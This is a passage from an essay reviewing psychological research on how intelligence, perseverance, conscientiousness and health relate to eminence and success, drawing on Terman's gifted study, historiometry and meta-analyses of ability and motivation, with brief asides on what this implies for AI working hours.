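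This counts against Cox's conclusion but does not refute it. Almost anyone who becomes president has already shown exceptional drive, so presidents may have differed too little in drive for it to matter. Removing names also does not remove any bias from biographers, who knew how each presidency had turned out. Simonton argues against a general halo effect by noting that experts' ratings of presidents' character and integrity do not correlate very highly with their ratings of greatness. But a halo could still affect ratings of drive, because it is much harder to admire a president's accomplishments without thinking him determined than without thinking him honest.

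Circumstances distinguished the great presidents from the others more than personality did. Years in office, years of war, assassination, scandal and having been a war hero accounted for 77% of the variance in one set of expert ratings, and adding Intellectual Brilliance raised the figure to 82%. Some of these circumstances may have affected what a president did, while others may have affected only how historians remember him.

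In a 2012 study by Simonton, Geir Overskeid and Cato Grønnerød, raters who did not know whom they were assessing judged the psychologist B. F. Skinner to be highly conscientious, meaning organised, diligent and reliable. A single case is limited evidence about eminent people in general.

Better evidence that sustained work matters comes from comparing people with themselves. In 1977 Simonton divided the careers of ten classical composers into five-year periods and counted the major and minor works in each. He found that composers tended to produce more major works in periods when they produced more altogether, though chance also played a large part. This comparison does not rely on anyone's opinion of a composer's character. It suggests that someone who can keep working will have more successes, at least if the extra work is as good as the rest.

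### The people nobody wrote about

Neither Galton nor Cox had a comparison group of people who were not eminent. For every persistent child who became a famous painter, a hundred others may have been just as persistent and remained unknown. If so, persistence would be common among eminent people even though it does little to make anyone eminent.

Simonton answers that eminence is a matter of degree, so researchers can compare the very eminent with the barely eminent. The differences are large enough to study. Daniele da Volterra, an apprentice of Michelangelo remembered chiefly for painting over the nudity in his master's *Last Judgment*, is not among Murray's 479 artists. In a count of musical performances that Simonton cites, Mozart accounted for 6.1%, about as much as the 150 least performed composers together. But Volterra had already found a master, a trade and a papal commission, so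 whatever separates him from Michelangelo may differ from what separates him from painters whom no biographer mentions.

The missing comparison group makes it hard to show that a trait helps, because that requires knowing how often people without fame had it. But a few famous people who lacked a trait are enough to show that it is not necessary, so historiometry is better at refuting claims of necessity than at establishing them.

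### Early health

Good health has been proposed as one requirement for achievement. In 1865 Galton wrote that highly eminent men almost always had a vast capacity for work and were usually more vigorous than average. He thought it a great mistake to associate intellectual power with feeble bodies.

Simonton and Song, however, found that in early life higher IQs went with better mental health but worse physical health. Since eminence rose with IQ, they concluded that both kinds of health were related to eminence indirectly, through intelligence. On these figures, a sickly childhood did not rule out eminence, and if anything it went with the kind of precocity that Cox measured.

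They offered two explanations, which Dienekes quotes. The first is that extraordinary achievement may require development very unlike the normal kind. One can imagine a child who is too ill to play outside and reads instead, though the data do not show that this happened. The second is selection. Suppose half of a population is bright and half is robust, independently of each other, and that anyone with at least one of these advantages becomes eminent. Among the eminent, everyone who isn't bright will be robust, but only half of the bright people will be. Intelligence and health will therefore be negatively correlated among the eminent, even though both helped people become eminent.

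Selection creates this pattern only when one advantage can make up for the lack of another. If eminence had required a minimum of both intelligence and early physical health, as a bottleneck model implies, picking out the eminent would have left the two unrelated. So if selection explains the result, intelligence could compensate for poor early physical health. The positive link between intelligence and mental health is harder to explain this way, because selection should have pushed that link downwards too.

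The need for health also varied by field. Commanders were substantially healthier than average when young, while imaginative writers had the worst mental health of any group despite their above-average IQs. Since commanders also had lower IQs, differences between fields may partly explain the conflict between intelligence and physical health. The weights in Simonton's model allow for these differences.

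This evidence does not show that people can do without health altogether, because Cox's sample could not include a child who died at six or an adult too ill ever to produce anything. People healthy enough to produce work could still become highly eminent despite a short life. In his 1976 analysis, Simonton found that creators who died young and creators who lived long tended to be more eminent than those in between.

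Illness in adult life affected how much the ten composers wrote in a given period, whereas Simonton found no such effect from stressful events, war or social rewards. If other kinds of work are similar, an AI's freedom from illness would gain it roughly the working time that people lose to illness. This would be a much smaller advantage than having a factor that gifted people need to achieve anything.

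## Studies that followed gifted people through life

Other psychologists have started with able children rather than famous adults, and followed them into adulthood. They can then compare people who succeeded with people who did not, using records made before either outcome.

The longest-running study of this kind began in California in 1921, when Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, searched for the children with the highest IQs among about 250,000 pupils. Teachers named the brightest and the youngest pupils in each class. Those who did well on a group test then took the Stanford-Binet, an individual intelligence test. Terman enrolled 856 boys and 672 girls, and he and his successors followed them beyond 1991.

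### Terman's most and least successful men

In *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (1947), Terman and Oden compared the most and least successful men in the group. Together with a vocational counsellor, they read the records of 730 men, mostly in their late twenties and thirties, and picked the 150 most successful and the 150 least successful, roughly the top and bottom fifths. They left out the women because they assumed most wanted to be housewives and knew of no way to identify the best ones.

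The judges asked how far each man had used his intelligence. Nearly all of the most successful worked in the professions or the higher ranks of business, including 27 university or college teachers, 24 lawyers and 16 physicians. About half of the least successful were clerks, skilled tradesmen, small retailers and the like. Six were unemployed and one was in prison. In 1940 the most successful men earned $387 a month on average, compared with $144 for the least successful. Ninety percent of the first group had graduated from college, compared with 37% of the second.

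Their mean childhood IQs on the Stanford-Binet were 155.0 and 150.0. Terman and Oden concluded that among people this intelligent, differences in success must be due largely to things other than intelligence.

The five-point gap is larger than it sounds, at about 0.44 standard deviations within these groups. On a harder test that the men took in 1940, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations. The more successful men's siblings had a mean childhood IQ of 135, against 120 for the siblings of the less successful men. A very high score is more likely to include some luck when the rest of the family scores lower, so the childhood tests may have overstated the less successful men's intelligence. But only 39 of the siblings had scores on record.

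The way the men were judged also produced some of the results. The criterion was how far a man had used his intelligence, and a doctorate is visible evidence of that, so the gap in education partly reflects the criterion, as Terman and Oden acknowledged. The gap in income is better evidence, because the judges gave pay little weight except in business and a few similar occupations.

### Family and opportunity

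The two groups had different family backgrounds. Half of the successful men's fathers had graduated from college, compared with 16% of the others' fathers. The successful men's parents owned an average of 427 books, compared with 290 for the others' parents. By 1940, 23% of the successful men and 38% of the others had lost their fathers.

Despite this, the two groups had learned almost equally well in elementary school. A gap opened in high school and widened in college, where 30% of the successful graduates averaged an A, against 6% of the others. Among those who went to college, both groups had earned about the same share of their expenses, so the need to work does not explain the difference in grades. These data cannot separate what the parents provided from what the sons inherited.

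The Second World War gave many of the less successful men a new opportunity. Between 1940 and 1944, the share of them in professional, semi-professional and managerial jobs rose from 17% to 38%, and their median income more than doubled. One had trained as an engineer but struggled to find engineering work. A war plant hired him, and he was soon earning $5,000 a year. He later opened his own consulting office. Before the war, some of these men had evidently lacked jobs that used their abilities. But the most successful men's incomes also nearly doubled, so they still earned about twice as much as the less successful men.

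Others had not been trying for what the judges counted as success. Some liked working with their hands, or wanted a job that left them free in the evenings. Terman and Oden wrote that the two groups often differed in little more than their level of aspiration. Only 31% of the less successful men said they had definitely chosen their occupation, compared with 75% of the more successful men, though men who are disappointed in their careers may be more inclined to say they drifted into them.

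### Perseverance

In 1940, before the judges formed the groups, the men, their wives and their parents rated the men's personalities on an 11-point scale, where 6 was average and lower scores meant more of the trait. The groups differed most clearly on three traits, including "integration toward goals", which roughly means having a settled purpose.

| Trait | Rated by | Most successful | Least successful | Gap in standard deviations |
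|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance | Self | 4.04 | 5.23 | 0.7 |
| | Wife | 3.39 | 5.11 | 0.9 |
| | Parents | 3.14 | 4.56 | 0.9 |
| Integration toward goals | Self | 4.72 | 6.05 | 0.8 |
| | Wife | 4.21 | 5.36 | 0.7 |
| | Parents | 3.87 | 5.48 | 1.0 |
| Self-confidence | Self | 4.68 | 5.64 | 0.5 |
| | Wife | 3.95 | 5.02 | 0.6 |
| | Parents | 3.96 | 4.99 | 0.6 |

The three sets of raters agree well with each other and with what Cox believed about historical geniuses. But they rated even the least successful men as more persevering than average, so few of these men can have been close to zero perseverance, the level at which a multiplicative model predicts no achievement.

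Comparing extremes also makes differences look large. On a bell curve, the average member of the top fifth stands about 2.8 standard deviations above the average member of the bottom fifth. A gap of 0.44 standard deviations in IQ therefore corresponds to a correlation with success of about 0.16 across the whole group, and a gap of 0.9 in perseverance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. IQ thus accounts for roughly 3% of the variance in success, and perseverance for roughly 9%.

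The narrow range of IQs in the sample also tilts this comparison towards perseverance. Gensowski (2013) notes in *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings* that the sample was very selective for IQ but not for personality. If the group had been chosen for extraordinary persistence instead, IQ might well have looked more important.

A more serious problem is that everyone who rated the men in 1940 knew how their careers were going. A promotion can make a man more confident and lead his wife to remember him as persevering. The judges also knew about the men's careers, and the files they read may have included the ratings.

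In 1922, when the men were about 12 on average, their parents and teachers rated them on will power and perseverance, self-confidence, forethought and desire to excel. The boys who later succeeded already scored about half a standard deviation higher on these four traits combined. This gap was much smaller than some of the gaps in 1940 and about the same as the gap in childhood IQ. Since ratings by parents and teachers are less reliable than IQ tests, the true difference in character was probably somewhat larger.

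By 1928 the gap in perseverance and desire to excel had grown to about 0.9 standard deviations. Part of that growth may have come from parents and teachers rating boys more highly because they did well at school. Over the same six years the gap in their ratings of the boys' intelligence grew from about 0.2 to 0.75, although the gap in test scores stayed much the same. The 1922 ratings are the best evidence that persistence came before success, because the two groups were then doing about equally well at school.

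In a follow-up published in 1968, Oden compared the 100 most successful and 100 least successful men at around age 50. The two groups again differed more clearly in drive and family background than in childhood IQ.

### Terman's help, and the children he missed

Terman intervened in his subjects' lives. *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (Stanford Magazine, 2000) reports that he helped several of them get into Stanford and other universities, and wrote many letters of recommendation. When 14-year-old Edward Dmytryk ran away from a violent father, a letter from Terman helped get him into a good foster home, and he grew up to direct 23 films. A quarter of the men and almost a third of the women said that being in the study had changed their lives. Albert Hastorf, who later ran the study, said Terman's help was what one would expect of a mentor but was "bad science".

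Terman in effect acted as a well-connected patron, one of the complements to intelligence that the study might have measured. His help makes the whole group a poor guide to what intelligence achieves on its own. It would distort the comparison between the two groups of men only if he helped some men more than others, and nobody knows whether he did.

In 1974, the psychologist Joan Freeman began a study with the comparison groups that Terman's study lacked. She followed children whom adults had labelled gifted, equally able children whom nobody had labelled, and children chosen at random. The labelled children had more emotional problems than the other two groups. By their mid-forties, the gifted had not reliably turned their success at school into outstanding success in life. More intelligent people still tended to be more successful, and hard work, emotional support and a positive outlook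 mattered throughout the sample.

Terman's critics often point out that his team tested and turned away two boys who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, and that none of the children he enrolled won a Nobel. The numbers are too small to show much. If one American child in a million wins a Nobel, and a very high IQ makes winning a thousand times more likely, 1,528 children with very high IQs would produce one or two winners on average, so it would not be very surprising if they produced none.

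### Lifetime earnings

The economist Miriam Gensowski used Terman's records to study earnings, which do not depend on anyone's judgement of success. In *Personality Traits Affect What You Earn* (2018), she reconstructed the annual earnings of 595 of the men from age 18 to 75 and compared men with the same IQ, family background and childhood health. Men one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness earned $567,000 more over their lives, about 17% of the average, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

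Men with higher IQs also earned more, even though every man in the sample already had a very high IQ. An extra 10 points went with about $200,000 more in earnings. One standard deviation of IQ within this group (about 11 points) was worth well under half as much as one standard deviation of conscientiousness. If we instead use the general population's standard deviation of 15 points, IQ was worth about half as much as conscientiousness.

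The men rated their own conscientiousness at around age 30, so success could have influenced their answers. But personality made no difference to earnings early in their careers and mattered most between their forties and sixties, so high pay is less likely to have produced the ratings. Extraversion, which parents and teachers had rated when the men were about 10, had a similar effect. Very friendly and helpful men, however, earned about $270,000 less than average ones.

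Gensowski also found evidence that complements multiply. Among men with a bachelor's degree, an introvert earned about $290,000 less over his life than a man of average extraversion. Among men with a master's degree or doctorate, the difference was about $760,000. If the effects only added, the difference would be the same at both levels. This interaction is between personality and education, not intelligence, so it supports the reply to Chollet only indirectly.

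### Ability within the top 1%

Terman's study has too few people at the very top to show whether intelligence eventually stops helping. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, is better suited to the question. It has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. For four of the groups, the researchers gave seventh-graders, who are about 12, the SAT, a university entrance test for students about five years older. The SAT is hard enough at that age that it can distinguish very able children from exceptional ones.

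In one analysis, researchers divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have doctorates, publications, patents and high incomes. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reviews this and similar studies and reports no apparent threshold beyond which more aptitude stops mattering.

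On the standard scale, the top 1% starts at an IQ of about 135, so these results contradict Chollet and Dixon's claim that intelligence adds little above about 130. The results don't show that achievement rises in proportion to intelligence. Some of the advantage may also come from opportunities that a high score brings, such as advanced classes and places at better universities.

An even more select group reached the top 0.01% before age 13, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156 or more. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 of these people with 586 graduate students from the top mathematics, engineering and physical science programmes in the United States. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were similarly and exceptionally successful.

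Universities had chosen the graduate students after years of good grades, sustained interest and hard work. The researchers had chosen the others by a test score alone, and many of them presumably lacked at least one of those advantages. Extreme ability seems to have made up for this on average, which fits the additive and multiplicative models better than the bottleneck model. However, anyone who takes a university entrance test at 12 probably has attentive parents or teachers.

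### Leaders among elite science students

*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) examined what separates people who already have both ability and opportunity. It followed 714 students surveyed in 1992, when they were in their first or second year at one of the top 15 US graduate programmes in their field. Twenty-five years later, the researchers searched public records for each of them. They counted people as leaders if they held a tenured post at a major research university or a senior position in a very large company or in government, or if they had at least 20 patents, 75 publications or $2.75 million in research grants. Including a few who qualified for comparable achievements, 152 people (21%) counted as leaders.

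This design avoids two of Terman's problems. The students described themselves before their careers began, and the criteria left little to the judges' discretion. But it provides almost no evidence about the role of intelligence. The leaders did no better on the graduate entrance test, on which about 30% of the men in both groups had the highest possible mathematics score.

The differences in interests were modest. Male leaders had scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than other men on interest in scientific investigation and 0.27 higher on the value they placed on discovering truth. Leaders of both sexes had described themselves as more self-confident and dominant, and their answers suggested greater conscientiousness. The researchers compared 129 interests, values, traits and preferences for each sex, enough for chance alone to produce about six apparently significant differences, so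 they relied on the overall pattern rather than any single result.

Working hours differed more, at least by the time about three-quarters of the participants reported on them in their mid-thirties:

| Hours worked per week | Leaders | Others | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 56.5 | 49.4 | 0.77 |
| Women | 51.9 | 46.0 | 0.50 |

A post at a research university may demand long hours, so the hours could be a cause or a result of getting the post. Some of the difference was already visible in graduate school. Women who later became leaders spent 58 hours a week on research and study as graduate students, compared with 51 for other women. Men who became leaders did not study significantly more than other men, but they spent about four fewer hours a week on leisure.

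The male leaders worked only 14% more hours a week than other men. If output rose in proportion to hours, that difference would be far too small to explain why one person became a leader and another an ordinary professional. The extra hours may compound, because what a scientist learns this year makes next year's work more productive, or they may reflect a stronger interest in the subject. An AI that ran all day and night would have a real but not overwhelming advantage, working about three times as many hours a week as the male leaders.

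McCabe and colleagues showed the personality profiles to the psychologist Robert Hogan. He doubted that these traits were the main reason for the leaders' achievements, but he thought the others' traits might have somewhat limited what they achieved.

Many of the others had good careers, and some were leaders outside science. The researchers argue that for some people, becoming a scientific leader would have meant giving up too much else. Like the careers of Terman's contented clerks, theirs show what some gifted people choose to do, which may be much less than they could do.

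### Health

If great success damaged people's health, that would be another reason why gifted people stop short of it. In *Wrecked by Success?*, Kell, McCabe and colleagues (2022) tested Freud's idea that success could ruin people, using data on 1,826 gifted people. They compared the well-being, self-judgments and medical problems of those who had exceptionally successful careers with those of equally able people of the same sex with more ordinary ones. In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, they conclude that success does not inevitably take a heavy toll.

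This leaves open whether good health helps people succeed. Successful people may be healthy because success requires it, or because money and status protected them. Terman's records can help separate these explanations because they go back to childhood. In 1922 the boys who later succeeded were not reliably healthier than the others, and in 1940 the two groups still rated their physical health about equally. In 1945, after several more years of unequal careers, 53% of the successful men called their health very good, compared with 35% of the others. Success may have improved their health, or at least how they rated it.

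The groups' mental health diverged earlier. They had not differed in nervous symptoms in 1922, but by 1928 parents and teachers reported them in 7% of the boys who would later succeed and 19% of those who would not. By 1940 the researchers judged 1% of the successful men and 11% of the others to be seriously maladjusted. Most of the boys were still studying or just starting work in 1928, so failed careers cannot explain the early symptoms, although poor grades might. Even in 1940, nearly two-thirds of the least successful men seemed well adjusted, so poor mental health can account for only a minority of the disappointing careers.

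## Meta-analyses of effort, personality and ability

Gifted children and elite graduate students are unusual, and most studies of them are small. Psychologists have far more data on ordinary students and employees, and they often use meta-analysis to pool many studies into one estimate of how much effort or ability matters on average. Some of the data also allow a direct test of whether the two multiply, meaning that each matters more when a person has more of the other.

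### The size of each effect

*A century of research on conscientiousness at work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) combined 92 meta-analyses covering 175 variables, including motivation, well-being and job performance. Conscientiousness correlated in the desirable direction with 98% of the variables, and the average correlation was 0.20.

A correlation (r) of 0.20 explains 4% of the variance. If two workers are picked at random, the more conscientious one will have the better outcome about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. This probability comes from the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which applies when both quantities follow bell curves.

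Even this may slightly overstate the effect of conscientiousness. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, found that journals had tended to leave out small effects, which inflated the correlation with job performance by about 30%, or 0.06. The effect also appears to be weaker in complex jobs, according to the University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success*. This may be because years of education weed out the least diligent people before they reach such jobs. The weaker effect matters here because eminence usually comes from complex work.

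The estimated correlation between cognitive ability and overall job performance depends heavily on statistical corrections. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), Paul Sackett and colleagues pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. They found a correlation of 0.16, which rose to 0.22 after they corrected for unreliable measures of performance and, in some studies, for range restriction. An influential 1998 review had estimated the correlation at 0.51.

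Much of the difference comes from the correction for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had rarely used the test to hire them, so their scores probably varied about as much as applicants' scores. Researchers still applied the large corrections derived from studies of applicants. Dropping the unjustified corrections lowered the estimate from older data to 0.31.

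The dispute continues. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the corrections and the higher estimates, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue for continued use of the tests. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* adds evidence for their side from older studies, in which ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job performance but at only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Sackett's team objects that hands-on tests measure the best people can do, whereas ratings reflect what they typically do. If so, both figures could be right, and much of the gap would reflect how people behave when they aren't being tested.

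The correlation has also changed over time. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, compared 649 estimates from four periods. Ability explained as much as 42.3% of the variance in job performance in historical data and as little as 2.6% in contemporary data. They attribute the drop to employers using university degrees as a stand-in for ability, so that people in the same occupation now have similar scores. That would weaken the correlation even if ability matters as much as it did before.

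Ability predicts school performance better than conscientiousness does. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (Cucina, Byle and Burtnick, 2025) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mammadov of 413,074 students in 267 samples. Ability and personality together explained 27.8% of the variance in academic performance. Ability accounted for 64% of the explained variance and conscientiousness for 28%. Qi and Wang reanalysed 84 studies of university students in *Revisiting the Big Five–academic performance association*. They found that, of the five main personality traits, conscientiousness remained the strongest predictor of academic performance after they allowed for the overlap between traits.

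The psychologist Angela Duckworth popularized the term "grit" for perseverance and lasting interest in long-term goals. *Much Ado about Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 88 samples with 66,807 people. Grit correlated only weakly with academic performance (about 0.18), but so strongly with conscientiousness (about 0.84) that the two are hard to tell apart. The perseverance half of the grit scale predicted performance better than the half about lasting interests.

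Grit did better at predicting who would stay at West Point, the US military academy. In *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019) followed 11,258 cadets there. Ability best predicted grades, but grit and physical fitness better predicted who would complete the initial training and who would graduate. The more intelligent cadets had slightly less grit and fitness. Selection at admission may explain this, just as selection may explain the similar pattern of intelligence and health among Cox's geniuses.

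| Trait and outcome | Correlation | Higher scorer does better, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and work outcomes in general | 0.20 | 56 |
| Grit and academic performance | 0.18 | 56 |
| Ability and job performance, observed | 0.16 | 55 |
| Ability and job performance, corrected | 0.22 | 57 |
| Ability and job performance, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 67 |

### Does ability matter more for people who try?

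Many management textbooks teach that performance equals ability times motivation. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*. None of the original studies had published all the statistics the test required, so the team asked the researchers for raw data. They accepted only objective tests of ability. They counted as motivation either a general tendency to strive or the effort someone put into a particular task. They left out conscientiousness because it includes traits such as orderliness that have little to do with effort.

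The meta-analysis covered 55 samples and 11,283 people for the separate effects of ability and motivation, and 40 samples and 8,507 people for their interaction. Ability and motivation were almost unrelated, with a corrected correlation of 0.07. Very able people are therefore only slightly more likely than others to be very motivated, and few people have a great deal of both.

Ability and motivation predicted job performance about equally well, with corrected correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Ability accounted for 83% of the variance in performance that the two explained together in training courses, and 71% in laboratory tasks. Effort on the task at hand predicted performance better (0.37) than a general tendency to strive did (0.23).

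To test for multiplication, they used moderated regression, which works as follows:

1. Convert each person's ability (A) and motivation (M) to standard scores, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
2. Find the values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ with which P = b₀ + b₁A + b₂M best predicts performance (P), and record how much of the variance it explains.
3. Multiply each person's A by their M, and fit a second equation, P = b₀ + b₁A + b₂M + b₃AM.
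4. Check how much more variance the second equation explains, and whether b₃ is positive.

In the second equation, an extra standard deviation of ability adds b₁ + b₃M to performance. Ability therefore helps everyone equally if b₃ is zero, and helps motivated people more than unmotivated people if b₃ is positive.

Adding the product of ability and motivation as a predictor raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.58. Van Iddekinge and colleagues attributed about 91% of the explained variance to the separate effects of ability and motivation, and about 9% to their interaction. These figures combine jobs, training and laboratory tasks. The interaction's share was 17% for job performance alone and 2% for laboratory tasks.

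Even 9% is probably too high an estimate for the interaction. A share of variance cannot be negative, so chance interactions in small samples raise the average instead of cancelling out. Of 67 analyses, 23 showed ability mattering noticeably more for motivated people, but 17 showed it mattering noticeably less. When the researchers later pooled the correlations before fitting the equations, adding the interaction raised the explained variance only from 20.2% to 20.4%, so the interaction made up about 1% of the explained variance.

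An extra standard deviation of ability added 0.22 standard deviations of performance for people one standard deviation below average in motivation, 0.24 for people with average motivation, and 0.25 for people one standard deviation above average.

### How a product can look like a sum

Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression*, objected that this method can detect an interaction but typically cannot show how much of an effect is additive. They imagined the actor and former wrestler Dwayne Johnson too absorbed in a video game to lift the barbell in front of him. His strength would contribute nothing, just as a strong wish to lift the barbell would not help someone who was paralysed. In both cases, multiplying strength by motivation correctly predicts zero lifting, while adding them does not.

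The problem is that the method fits ability and motivation first, so it credits them with all the variance they share with their product. Vancouver and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated cases. They drew two factors with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and made the outcome the exact product of the two. The additive equation still explained 98% of the variance in the outcome.

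A little algebra shows why. Write the factors as 1 + u and 1 + v, where u and v are each person's deviations from an average of 1. Their product is:

(1 + u)(1 + v) = 1 + u + v + uv

Only the last term, uv, is an interaction. If the factors are independent and each has a standard deviation of c, then u and v together contribute 2c² to the variance and uv contributes c⁴. The interaction's share of the variance is therefore c²/(2 + c²). In the simulation the standard deviation was a fifth of the mean, so c was 0.2 and the share was 2%.

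The interaction's share of the variance stays small even when the factors vary a lot. In the earlier example of five factors multiplied together, the standard deviation of each factor is about 53% of its mean. If two factors varied and the other three were fixed, the interaction between the two would account for only about 12% of the variance. Yet people with good values on all five achieve 245 times as much as a typical person. So a finding that 91% of the explained variance is additive does not rule out a multiplicative model, even one with enormous effects at the extremes.

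Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues replied in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects* that the simulation did not isolate an interaction. They defined a purely multiplicative effect as what remains of the product after removing the separate effects of both factors. They pointed out that such an effect would make ability harmful to people with low motivation, which is unrealistic. Their point about terminology is sound, but it doesn't answer the objection. People who say that performance is ability times motivation mean the ordinary product that Vancouver's team simulated, not an effect that makes ability harmful.

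They also applied the test their critics preferred, which checks only whether b₃ differs significantly from zero. It did in 7 of 69 analyses, and in 5 of those 7 ability mattered more for motivated people. But most of the studies were too small for this to be strong evidence. They averaged 215 people, enough to detect an interaction that explained an extra 5% of the variance in performance. Ability and motivation together explained only about 10% before corrections. If performance were the product of ability and motivation, as in the simulation, the interaction would add only about 0.2%, and a study would need roughly 3,500 people to have a good chance of detecting it. The one study that was large enough, with 9,396 people in military training, found no significant interaction.

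The slopes are better evidence for the additive model. Suppose performance were the product of ability and motivation, and motivation varied as much as the factors in the five-factor example. With an average effect of 0.24, the effect of ability would then rise from about 0.11 for people one standard deviation below average in motivation to about 0.37 for people one standard deviation above. It actually rose from 0.22 to 0.25. Poor measures of motivation would shrink the difference, but they would have to be close to worthless to shrink it this much.

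If ability and motivation multiply, the slopes imply that the standard deviation of motivation is only about 6% of its average. That seems too small, since working hours alone varied about three times as much among the elite science graduates. Either ability and motivation mostly add up in ordinary work, or the way researchers measured performance hid the multiplication.

### Later tests

More recent studies, mainly of students, have found similar results. Cucina and colleagues used Project TALENT, a survey that tested more than 300,000 American high school students around 1960. In a follow-up survey, more than 35,000 of them had earned a bachelor's degree and reported their college grades. The interaction between ability and conscientiousness was statistically significant, as tiny effects often are in samples this large, but it added almost nothing to the prediction of college grades. The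 slope for ability was 0.19 among less conscientious students, 0.20 among those in the middle and 0.21 among more conscientious ones.

Cucina and colleagues also summarise three studies of school pupils. Friedrich and Schütz (2023) found that intelligence and conscientiousness independently predicted the grades of 3,775 German pupils in their 13th year of school, with no interaction between the two. Lechner and colleagues (2021), with 18,637 German students, found a weak interaction in mathematics. Wang and Zhang (2021) measured self-control instead of conscientiousness and found no interaction with ability.

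Cerasoli's doctoral dissertation, *Performance = ability x motivation*, found that motivation and capability interacted in the expected direction among university students. The effect was much smaller than expected, and its strength depended partly on whether students had the resources critical to the task. A test with two factors can therefore miss an interaction that involves a third.

### The measuring scale

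The units in which researchers score performance could have hidden a multiplicative effect of ability and motivation. Suppose someone with neither produces 1 unit of work, and ability and motivation each double output. A person with one of them then produces 2 units, and a person with both produces 4. Ability adds one unit for an unmotivated person and two for a motivated person, which is an interaction. On a logarithmic scale that counts doublings, the same outputs are scored as 0, 1 and 2. Ability now adds one point whether or not the person is motivated, so the interaction disappears.

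| How output is scored | Neither | Ability only | Motivation only | Both | Ability adds, unmotivated | Ability adds, motivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Doublings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Units, with a maximum score of 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Units, with a maximum score of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A supervisor who rates employees from 1 to 5 might well work like the second row. An employee who sells twice as much as a good colleague may get one more point, and one who sells four times as much may get two. Such ratings would make effects that multiply look as if they add. Most of the job studies that Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled used supervisors' ratings to measure performance.

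Grades and ratings also have a maximum. An American student with straight As has a grade average of 4.0 whether she barely earned them or could have done much harder work. This ceiling can remove an interaction, as in the third row, or reverse it so that ability appears to matter less for motivated people, as in the fourth. Domingue (2022) warns more generally that the estimated interaction can be biased when the outcome's scale does not fit the assumptions of the statistical model.

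Tests in natural units, such as sales, patents or money, would therefore be useful. Van Iddekinge and colleagues separated objective measures from subjective ones, and the effect of ability on the objective measures hardly changed with motivation (0.30, 0.30 and 0.31). But most of these measures were scores on simulated laboratory tasks, which can also have a ceiling. Gensowski's study of Terman's men measured outcomes in dollars, but the interaction it found was between extraversion and education. No study in the meta-analysis tracked people's ability, effort and real output over decades.

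Whether factors add or multiply also depends on which scale one cares about. Factors that add only on a scale where each step is a doubling are multiplicative for someone interested in how many discoveries people make, rather than how their supervisors rate them.

### From ordinary work to eminence

In their reply, Van Iddekinge and colleagues dismiss the example of the idle strongman, arguing that workers with zero motivation tend to quit or get fired. This is a good reason to expect additive results in offices, but it also means the studies leave out the people whose lack of motivation might have cancelled out their ability, which limits what the results can show about achievement in general. Cucina and colleagues likewise included only students who had completed a degree. The West Point data are the exception because they include the cadets who left, and in those data grit was a better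 predictor than ability of who stayed.

Almost everyone in these studies made some attempt at the task, because an employer had assigned it or a teacher had set the exam. Eminence often comes from work that nobody assigned. Nearly everyone clever enough to make progress on a particular unsolved problem spends no time on it. They may be highly motivated in general, but they have almost no motivation to work on that problem, so their ability contributes almost nothing to it. Near-zero motivation for a task is therefore much more common among people who might have achieved something remarkable than among employees doing their jobs.

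Small average effects can also become large at the extremes. If conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.20 with performance, a person two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness is 1.3 times as likely as someone of average conscientiousness to be in the top half for performance, 2.8 times as likely to be in the top 1%, and about seven times as likely to be in the top one in a million. Even so, the more conscientious person has less than one chance in 200,000 of reaching the top one in a million. These figures assume only bell curves and an additive effect, but nobody has checked that the relationship holds that far out.

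The studies suggest that being a bit lazy reduces the benefit of high ability but does not cancel it, so it is a poor explanation for why some gifted people achieve little. By the corrected estimates for job performance, a worker three standard deviations above average in ability, with average motivation, should perform about 0.87 standard deviations above average. If the same worker's motivation is one standard deviation below average, the prediction is still about 0.57 above. If shortages of motivation or other traits explain why gifted people seldom achieve in proportion to their intelligence, then either the shortages are severe or people have several at once.

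People could also perform poorly because they lack something other than ability or motivation. Together, these two explain only about a quarter of the variance in job performance, even after corrections for measurement error and range restriction. The rest must come from things these studies did not measure, which could include health, training, colleagues, the quality of the job and luck.

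## Natural experiments and large records on opportunity, health and connections

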